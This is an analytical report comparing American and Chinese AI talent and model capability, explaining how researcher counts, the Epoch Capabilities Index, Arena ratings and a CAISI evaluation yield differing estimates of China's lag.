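MacroPolo also looked up all 955 researchers who had a paper selected for oral presentation at NeurIPS in 2022, and it treats them as roughly the top 2 per cent of the field. The United States was still by far the most common place of work in this smaller group.

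A broader definition of an AI researcher raises China's count relative to America's. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts about 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The ratio is 3.6 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 among NeurIPS authors. The Economist reports that students make up 47 per cent of China's researchers in this data and about 30 per cent of the West's. If the American share is also 30 per cent, leaving out students reduces the ratio to about 2.8 to 1.

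MacroPolo had noticed a similar pattern in studies that rank researchers by citations, where China's share rises as the number of papers grows and the threshold for inclusion falls. The broad count might be better for forecasting how quickly firms will adopt AI, because adoption needs many competent engineers. The oral-presentation group is more relevant to research breakthroughs, but its published results are four years old.

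AI World recorded the institutions named on every accepted paper in 2025 instead of using a sample. Its count also shows that Chinese and American institutions account for a large share of authorships, but institution names alone don't show where the authors studied.

### Why most Chinese researchers in America stayed

Conference samples show where people are at one moment. To find out whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States, Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time. They returned to MacroPolo's random sample of 675 authors from 2019, 100 of whom had taken a first degree in China and worked or studied at an American institution. In 2025 they looked up where those 100 were.

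Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. American institutions lost a little over 2 per cent of the group a year. With only 100 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who stayed runs from about 79 to 92 per cent, so the true rate could be close to the 90 per cent that was usual for Chinese doctoral graduates before tensions between the United States and China rose.

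Even a small number of departures can matter. Two of the ten who went back founded companies, and one of them, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Two others took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

An analysis from Stanford University seems to suggest the opposite. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the analysis found more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 model "never left China for schooling or work". The Stanford analysts said this challenged the assumption that the United States has a natural lead in AI talent. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. The two findings are compatible because the core group is smaller and someone can work abroad without taking a degree there.

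The retention study and the DeepSeek analysis cover different groups of people. The retention study includes only people who had moved to the United States by 2019, so it leaves out anyone who never left China. The DeepSeek analysis covers people who worked for a Chinese company, so it leaves out those who stayed in America. Suppose 1,000 people take first degrees in China, 300 of them move to the United States and 30 of those later return. Then 90 per cent of those who moved have stayed in America, while 700 of the 730 now working in China, or 96 per cent, have never left.

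DeepSeek's authors are evidence that China can train strong researchers at home, but they are weak evidence about whether Chinese researchers in America are going back. The retention study doesn't measure how many new graduates choose America. Sheehan and Zhuang saw signs that fewer were doing so. In the Carnegie data, the share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025.

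China is keeping a larger share of its graduates, but the number working abroad has also grown because the whole group is much larger. Scaling the Carnegie samples up to the whole conference gives about 1,900 Chinese-educated authors working outside China in 2022 and about 4,600 in 2025. The United States does not have fewer of these researchers, and their share of all researchers working there rose by four percentage points, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

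Younger researchers may behave differently from the 100 people in the retention study, many of whom now have permanent posts. The Economist found that 28 per cent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2019. This measure includes people who studied in Europe or elsewhere and those who graduated after 2019. Returnees told the newspaper that they had returned for jobs, interesting opportunities and family, although some still considered the American research environment stronger.

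The 2025 sample may not yet reflect the most recent changes in American policy. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes that many authors in the sample chose their country of study or work years earlier, before the latest visa restrictions and cuts to research funding.

### Counting a company's researchers

National totals don't show how many researchers a particular laboratory has. The simplest measure of a company is its headcount. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

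A company's headcount includes sales, legal and office staff as well as researchers, and the mix differs between companies. If researchers made up 30 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 80 per cent of DeepSeek's, for example, Anthropic would have 7.5 times as many researchers, not 20 times as many. Neither percentage is known, so the 20-to-1 headcount ratio is weak evidence about the relative size of the research teams.

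Analysts can estimate how many researchers a company employs by searching a site such as LinkedIn for people who name the company as their employer, then keeping those whose job titles or past work suggest research. The count misses people who have no profile and includes some who left without updating theirs. Titles are also ambiguous, because several American laboratories call both engineers and researchers "member of technical staff". Comparisons with China are harder because LinkedIn closed its Chinese jobs app in 2023, so an analyst would have to combine sites with different users.

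Author lists are more directly tied to the work, but developers decide whom to include. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including staff from marketing, design and management. A technical paper may list only researchers, so comparing the lengths of two lists can mislead even when both are complete. The lists are more useful for studying contributors' backgrounds. At least 15 per cent of the GPT-5 contributors had a degree from a Chinese institution, and according to a leaked list, half of the first researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

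Publication records also give totals for companies. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports 992 AI researchers at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba, compared with 3,453 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation. Academics have to publish to advance their careers, while companies may prefer to keep results secret, so these totals probably undercount company researchers relative to those at universities and institutes.

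The same problem affects rankings of institutions at NeurIPS. MacroPolo divides each paper's credit equally among its authors, so a paper with two authors at different institutions earns each institution half a point. Google ranked first in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment puts Peking University first in 2025. Google could have lost first place because it published less, because Peking University published more, or both, so the ranking can't show whether Google's research became weaker.

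### What pay says about talent

Pay is an indirect measure, since a company that pays more should be able to attract better researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month and get 14 months' salary a year, for a total of between $100,000 and $200,000. Epoch puts the American salaries at about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

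Other accounts of the pay gap differ widely. Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. An eighth of $350,000 is about $44,000, less than half the lowest DeepSeek salary in Epoch's range, so her ratio probably describes a different group, such as senior researchers with large share awards. Damien Ma considers pay in China's AI industry fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). These accounts could all be right for different companies and levels of seniority. Epoch's figures are the easiest to interpret because Epoch specifies both.

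Epoch AI thinks that the companies with the most compute probably also have the best talent, and the salary gap supports this. But salaries also depend on how much money a company has raised and how many rivals are trying to hire the same people, so a researcher could double her pay by moving from Hangzhou to San Francisco without becoming more skilled. Researchers also choose jobs for reasons other than pay. Qian argues that Chinese laboratories struggle to recruit from America partly because their shortage of compute leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. More compute may therefore help a company attract better researchers, which makes it hard to tell whether compute or talent led to a better model.

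### Why talent estimates are less precise than compute estimates

Conference samples miss most of the people who develop frontier models if their employers don't publish. The Economist warns that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories, while Chinese researchers have stronger incentives to present at NeurIPS and more often work on open models. Counting the missing researchers could reverse the result for 2025, when China led by 6.4 percentage points, or about 1,600 people across the whole conference. The two countries would be level if American laboratories employed 1,600 more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese ones did. That is three to four times the number of contributors listed for GPT-5, not all of whom were researchers.

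Ma and Yang acknowledge that their sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry. According to the Hindustan Times, they say this affects the direction of the trend for Europe but not for the United States or China. A sample of conference authors also can't show how many researchers never submit papers.

Even a perfect count of researchers would be a poor guide to research output. One exceptional researcher may contribute more than ten average ones, but a headcount weights them all equally. Output also depends on compute per researcher. If two laboratories each had 500 researchers, but one had a million H100e and the other 50,000, the first could give each researcher 2,000 H100e for experiments and the second only 100. DeepSeek's R1 shows that a small company can produce an important model, so output is not necessarily proportional to headcount. It is unclear how much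 of that success was due to skill, since DeepSeek could also build on ideas from other laboratories.

AI systems now do part of the research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite Alphabet's statement that AI generates half of Google's new code. They expect automation could lead companies to employ fewer researchers, in which case headcount might fall while progress speeds up. Automation also makes companies harder to compare, because a company with better internal models or more compute to run them gets more work done per employee.

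Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track researcher headcount, the distribution of their compute, and the capital share of research spending, which is roughly the share that goes to equipment and computing rather than people. A rising capital share could be a sign that machines are replacing researchers' work. Outsiders can estimate headcount and the use of compute from public sources, but companies would have to disclose most of the other information.

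Compute estimates have two advantages over talent estimates. Analysts can convert different chips into H100e, while no accepted formula converts a doctoral student into a fraction of a senior researcher. They can also check a compute estimate against independent records, such as power and spending. The upper end of Epoch's 90 per cent interval for OpenAI's compute is about 1.75 times the lower end. Estimates of national compute differ on the size of the American lead, but all put the United States first. Talent measures don't establish which country is ahead, because China's lead among published researchers could disappear if the count included everyone in closed laboratories.

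## Measuring a capability gap in months

Compute and talent are inputs. To compare results, researchers test the finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But a difference in scores is hard to interpret. If an American model answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly and a Chinese one 60 per cent, the Chinese developer could be a few weeks behind or more than a year. Analysts therefore often express the gap as a lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it.

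A single benchmark is a poor way to measure lags over several years, because it stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, and because developers don't all report results on the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains.

### Putting different tests on one scale

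The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes above and below that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities close to 145.4, and worse at separating those far above or below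 it.

Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together. The model uses only the benchmark scores, not release dates, compute or the developer's name.

For example, suppose all benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Model X took only benchmark A and model Z took only benchmark B, and both scored 50 per cent. A third model, Y, took both, scoring 73 per cent on A and 50 per cent on B. The formula puts Y's capability 10 points above A's difficulty and equal to B's. B must therefore be 10 points harder than A, which makes Z 10 points more capable than X, even though X and Z have no test in common. In the real data, many models link the benchmarks and their results partly conflict, so Epoch looks for the range of values that fits all the scores reasonably well.

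A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to get an ECI. Scores near zero or 100 per cent are less informative, because models of very different capability can get similar scores on the same test.

The scores determine only how far apart the models are, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other measures of progress need not rise in proportion. For example, when Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time.

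Epoch publishes each model's average estimate with a 90 per cent credible interval. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90 per cent probability that the true value lies within that interval. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores, so each interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

The intervals don't cover errors in the method itself, such as its assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, says the assumption is "of course not the case" and makes it mainly for simplicity. A model that is excellent in one field and weak elsewhere may get a low ECI. Google DeepMind, one of the companies the index ranks, funded the paper, and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch controls the index.

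### Two ways to turn points into months

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025. In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, it scores 146.47, with an interval from 144.77 to 147.68.

One way to measure the lag of DeepSeek's model is to find when an American model first reached its score. The first to do so was OpenAI's o3, which scores 147.06 and came out on 16 April 2025, seven and a half months before DeepSeek's model. The lag is the same at the bottom of DeepSeek's interval, because Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, falls just short of it at 144.63. At the top of the interval, the first American model to match DeepSeek is GPT-5, released in August, and the lag is less than four months.

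Epoch uses a variant of this method. It counts the lag from the last date on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, and treats models within one point as equal. By this rule, o3 was equal to DeepSeek-V3.2, and American models pulled ahead on 10 June 2025, when OpenAI released o3-pro, so the lag is 5.7 months. But o3-pro's score of 147.51 is only 1.04 points above DeepSeek's. If o3-pro had scored 0.05 points lower, the count would start with GPT-5 and the lag would be 3.8 months.

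The other way is to divide the gap in points by the leader's rate of progress. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the day DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, the leading model was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.06. The gap was about 6.6 points:

6.6 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 = 5.6 months

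The ends of DeepSeek's interval correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 7.1 months. Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.07 and widened the gap to 8.6 points, or 7.4 months.

| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Since an American model first scored as high (o3) | 7.5 |
| Since the American leader was last within one point | 5.7 |
| Points behind Gemini 3 Pro, at 14 points a year | 5.6 |
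| Points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, at 14 points a year | 7.4 |

Looking up when a leading model first matched the trailing model's score requires no assumption about the rate of progress, but the result can jump by months when that score changes slightly, because leading models come out at irregular intervals. Dividing the score gap by a rate of progress gives a smoother result, but the analyst has to choose the period over which to measure the rate.

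Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the statistical model. In an older edition, whose newest models date from December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.60, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2, about twice as wide as in the later edition. By those scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro had come within a point of DeepSeek-V3.2 in March 2025, about eight months earlier, and GPT-5.2 Pro was 7.4 points ahead, or about six months.

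Analysts need to take both scores from the same edition. GPT-5.2 Pro's score rose from 152.03 in the older edition to 155.07 in the newer one. Comparing DeepSeek's old score with GPT-5.2 Pro's new one would give a lag of nine months, longer than either edition gives for this pair.

### Seven months on average since 2023

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch applied the one-point rule to every day in the period. For each day, it took the best Chinese model released so far, found the last date on which the American leader was no better, and counted the time in between. It left out the first model in each country's series (Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, from the Chinese start-up Baichuan) because they were probably not at the frontier.

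The maximum of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. This lag partly reflects slow progress in the United States. In the September 2026 edition, the best American score rose by only about 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 came out, so a small difference between two Chinese models can change the lag by almost a year. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scores 124.59 in that edition, more than a point below GPT-4. With DeepSeek-V2 as China's best model, the lag would have reached almost 15 months in early June 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B then came out, scoring only 0.75 points higher than DeepSeek-V2. That was close enough to GPT-4 to count as equal, so the lag would have immediately fallen to just over three months.

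Dividing the score gap by the frontier's annual rate of progress gives a steadier measure of the same event. The best American model in early June 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 128.80. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, and at that rate Qwen2-72B reduced China's lag from 8.4 to 6.9 months. At the later rate of 14 points a year, the same score gaps would be 3.6 and 3.0 months.

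Because of these sudden jumps, Epoch's average is more informative than its minimum or maximum. But the average covers almost three years, so it does not show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

A more recent comparison gives a similar result. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch put Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At 14 points a year, that would be about seven or eight points.

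This comparison covers one pair of models, and neither is necessarily its country's best. Tom's Hardware, using a different index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the leading public model and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese one. The lag between those two could be longer or shorter, and other tests can give quite different gaps for the same models.

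### Lags between companies

The same method works for single companies if the analyst counts a company's lag only from the date a better model appears, as Epoch does. If the analyst counted from the date anyone first reached the company's score, the leading company would appear to start falling behind its own model the day after releasing it.

Applying the one-point rule to the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026 gives these lags behind the best model from any company:

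| Company | Range from January 2025 to August 2026 (months) | On 1 September 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0–0.8 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0–5.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0–7.1 | 5.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 0–8.0 | 5.9 |

OpenAI was never more than about three weeks behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on 1 September 2026, at 162.48, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point lower and so counts as equal. If such close scores didn't count as equal, OpenAI would have been almost three months behind.

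The wide ranges for the other companies result mostly from the timing of their releases. A company falls another month behind for every month it releases nothing better, then catches up in a single day when it does. Google DeepMind was seven months behind on 17 November 2025 and took the lead the next day by releasing Gemini 3 Pro. SpaceXAI caught up with the leaders when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, but fell six months behind before it released a better model in February 2026. A company's lag on a single date can therefore be a poor guide to how good its research is.

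Google DeepMind's lag in September 2026 also depends on which models it chose to release. Its best model in the data was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its series of smaller models. The newest of its larger Pro models was six months old.

Moonshot's best model at the time, Kimi K3, was also 5.9 months behind, as were the best models from Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The three models score between 156.15 and 157.33, and they have the same lag because the rule counts from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 for all of them. So a Chinese company could be level with two of the largest American developers while China as a whole trailed by almost six months. The national lag depends only on each country's best model, so it is a poor guide to the typical company.

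### Why open-weight models seem closer than Chinese ones

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. An earlier Epoch analysis found a gap of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 gap is smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed.

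The 2026 analysis uses a more lenient rule for catching up. Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark scores and recalculates the ECI from each one. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these samples, so it falls short only when the closed model is clearly better.

An open model can pass this test with a noticeably lower score than a closed one. If the difference between their scores has a standard error of two points, for instance, the open model would count as equal even if it scored up to about 3.3 points lower. The frontier takes almost three months to rise by that much. Noisier scores also produce a shorter measured lag, because fewer differences are clear.

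Epoch says the average lag would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed one's. The gap in points suggests a longer lag. Open models were eight points behind on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, eight points is almost seven months of progress. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

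The two figures also cover different periods: China's average lag of seven months includes the long lag behind GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, while the open-weight figure covers only five months of 2026. But this seems to matter less than the rule. Applying the one-point rule to the best Chinese models over the same five months, with the scores from September 2026, gives an average lag of about six months.

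Open-weight models from outside China help explain why the open-weight lag was shorter than China's in the earlier years. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, scored 128.97, more than three points above the best Chinese model at the time.

If an analyst measured all Chinese models and Chinese open-weight models by the same rule over the same dates, the lag for all Chinese models could not be longer, because the best Chinese model is always at least as good as the best Chinese open-weight one. Epoch's two published averages are therefore not evidence that open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Chinese models are.

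### Unreleased models and release delays

All these lags compare publicly available models, but companies also have finished models that they haven't released or use only internally. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so its estimate may be too low. Even a public model may have too few benchmark results for an ECI score.

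Even for models that do come out, the release date can be months after the end of training. This affects the lag only if the two sides wait for different lengths of time:

lag in finished models = lag in releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a Chinese model comes out seven months after an equally good American one. If the American developer held its model back for four months after training and the Chinese developer for one, the Chinese developer finished training ten months after the American one. If both waited four months, they finished training seven months apart.

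Outsiders rarely know how long these delays are, but an announcement sometimes shows the minimum length. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later. Counting from the announcement instead of the release would raise DeepSeek-V3.2's lag behind o3 from 7.5 to 11.4 months, although the version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced. DeepSeek also needed some time between finishing its model and publishing it, and accounting for that would shorten the lag again. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as published in February 2025 but dates the release of the version it tested to April, so the choice of date changes SpaceXAI's position by seven weeks.

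The open-weight lag may also be longer than estimated. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. This is probably because open-weight developers work harder to improve their scores on public benchmarks. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, the same problem could make China's lag look shorter than it is.

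## Why different tests give different gaps between US and Chinese models

In spring 2026, two reports reached very different conclusions about Chinese models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead. About two weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's figure is close to the average lag of seven months on the ECI. Stanford's figure looks so different mainly because it measures people's preferences and expresses them in a misleading unit.

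### What a 39-point lead on Arena means

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating, 1,503. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the lower rating.

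This percentage is meaningless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. With the same votes, the American lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent if Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, and grow to 8.4 per cent if it subtracted 1,000.

Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. On the usual chess scale, it predicts how often voters will prefer the higher-rated model:

share of votes for the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

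Under the formula, a 39-point lead means voters would choose the American model over the Chinese one in about 56 of 100 comparisons. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the best American model, the split was almost exactly even.

A narrow lead in votes can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose an American and a Chinese model handle 88 per cent of requests equally well and split those votes evenly, but only the American model can handle the other 12 per cent. The American model would get 44 + 12 = 56 per cent of the votes. The Chinese model's rating would be only about 40 points lower, even though it would be useless to someone who needed help with that 12 per cent.

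The ratings can also be converted into a lag in months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month, so 39 points represent about five months of progress. This estimate is rough because Arena's ratings also depend on who votes and which other models are included. Still, it suggests that Stanford's and CAISI's findings are much closer than their headlines imply.

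The Next Web (2026) added to the confusion by comparing two different measures. It wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 per cent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in benchmark scores, but the 2.7 per cent is a percentage of an Arena rating, so they can't be read as a trend.

A newer claim has a sounder basis, because it compares scores that have a real zero, but it is still hard to interpret. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 3 per cent in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. He compared scores on LiveBench, a benchmark marked out of 100, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Comparing the marks each model lost, 18.9 for DeepSeek's and 16.6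 for Anthropic's, gives a gap of 14 per cent instead. Neither percentage shows how long DeepSeek would need to catch up.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two aren't public. One is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the other is PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. The table compares DeepSeek's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

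| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
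| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

To combine the results, CAISI uses item response theory, as the ECI does, but estimates the difficulty of each task instead of each whole benchmark. It gives the five fields equal weight. Its scale works like Arena's, except that the model competes against a task:

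chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) ÷ 400))

GPT-5.5 has a capability score of 1,260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has a score of 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

CAISI then drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models and compared when each line reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's score has a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in those eight months, so 28 points equal only about two weeks of American progress.

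The choice of benchmarks matters far more than this margin. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the top of Stanford's comparison, on the three mathematics tests, but on cybersecurity its score was less than half of GPT-5.5's. The gap would have looked small in an evaluation that covered only mathematics and science, and very large in one that covered only cybersecurity and abstract reasoning.

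Some of the gaps are small because the tests are saturated, meaning the best model already answers 96 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gap is only six percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro makes two and a half times as many mistakes as GPT-5.5. Errors in the questions can also lower the highest score a model can achieve. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2 to 42 per cent.

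The two models are only five points apart on FrontierScience, and saturation doesn't explain the small gap because both still have room to improve. DeepSeek's model seems to be closer to the frontier in science than in cybersecurity.

### Known tests and self-reported scores

DeepSeek's own report gives a much shorter lag. By its results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond. The difference came largely from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not included, such as PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test. Choosing different benchmarks changed the estimated lag by about six months.

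A developer can choose tests on which its model does well. It can also train the model for tests it expects others to use, for example on similar questions. In the worst case, the training data includes the actual questions, which researchers call contamination, and the model may remember answers it couldn't have worked out. Private benchmarks make this harder.

CAISI's results fit this explanation, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was only seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 34 behind on the private one, PortBench. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both tests, with 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 per cent on PortBench, against 74 and 44. Unless OpenAI also trained its small model towards the public test, PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The largest gap was on the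 cybersecurity test, which CAISI doesn't list among its private benchmarks. Contamination may have made V4 Pro look better, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

Arena has no fixed set of questions, but developers can still adapt their models to it. According to Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues found that extra data from Arena-style conversations improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. They also argue that companies can test several variants of a model privately and keep the one voters like best. American developers face the same suspicion. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings and of possibly training on test questions, which Meta disputed.

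### A US agency grading a Chinese rival

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on AI chips, so it's reasonable to ask whether CAISI will grade a Chinese company fairly. But it isn't obvious which result the department would prefer, since a large gap would suggest that its controls work and a small one would support calls to tighten them.

CAISI took some precautions against bias. It fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek's model with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and gave all models the same software for using tools and the same limits on tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). But CAISI still had to choose the benchmarks and how much each subject counted, and it made cybersecurity, where V4 Pro was weakest, a fifth of the result. Outsiders also can't repeat the PortBench test, and CAISI had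 not yet published a full account of its method when it released the results.

Evidence from outside the US government, including the ECI, suggests that eight months is somewhat high but not unreasonable. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the lag at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity and found it comparable on short tasks to an American model released five months earlier, but worse on longer simulated attacks than a model released seven months earlier.

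### Kimi K3 against American models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Moonshot, Arena's voters, a testing firm and two governments had compared it with the best American models and got very different results.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 35 benchmark results. K3 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, lower on 14 and the same on one, and Moonshot had no Sol score for the other. Five of K3's 19 wins were by less than one point, including OfficeQA Pro, where it scored 63.3 to Sol's 63.2. Against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, K3 scored higher on 12 benchmarks, lower on 22 and the same on one. Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed both American models overall.

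The post also compares models under different conditions. Many of the tests require a harness, the software that lets a model run commands, edit files and use other tools. Moonshot often ran K3 in its own harness and Sol in OpenAI's, and it copied some other scores from public rankings. K3's score changed by less than a point in the two cases where Moonshot tried another harness.

Refusals probably mattered more. A later model card from Moonshot AI, also titled *Kimi K3*, discloses that OpenAI's safeguards blocked Sol on 10 of the 80 tasks in Moonshot's internal coding test, because the test includes cybersecurity work. Sol scored 64.8 and K3 scored 72.9. If the blocked tasks counted as zero, Sol averaged about 74 on the other 70, so the refusals could explain K3's whole lead, though K3's score on those 70 tasks is unknown. Sol's 64.8 is the relevant figure for a customer who will run into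 the safeguards, but it is too low for comparing what the two developers can build.

Even the number of wins changed between K3's launch post and its model card. The model card gives K3 higher scores on Toolathlon and APEX-Agents, two tests of multi-step work with software tools. The new scores put K3 ahead of Sol on both, raising its wins from 19 to 21.

Arena's voters also ranked K3 near the top. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 tied with Sol on text and led in front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). Axios warned that K3 had been available for only a few hours and that early results might overstate how reliably it would do real work.

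The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index the next day, with a score of 57. That was two points behind Sol and three behind Claude Fable 5. By early September, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* listed K3 at 44 and Sol at 47, because a new version of the index had lowered both scores. Comparing K3's September score with Sol's from July would give a gap of 15 points instead of three.

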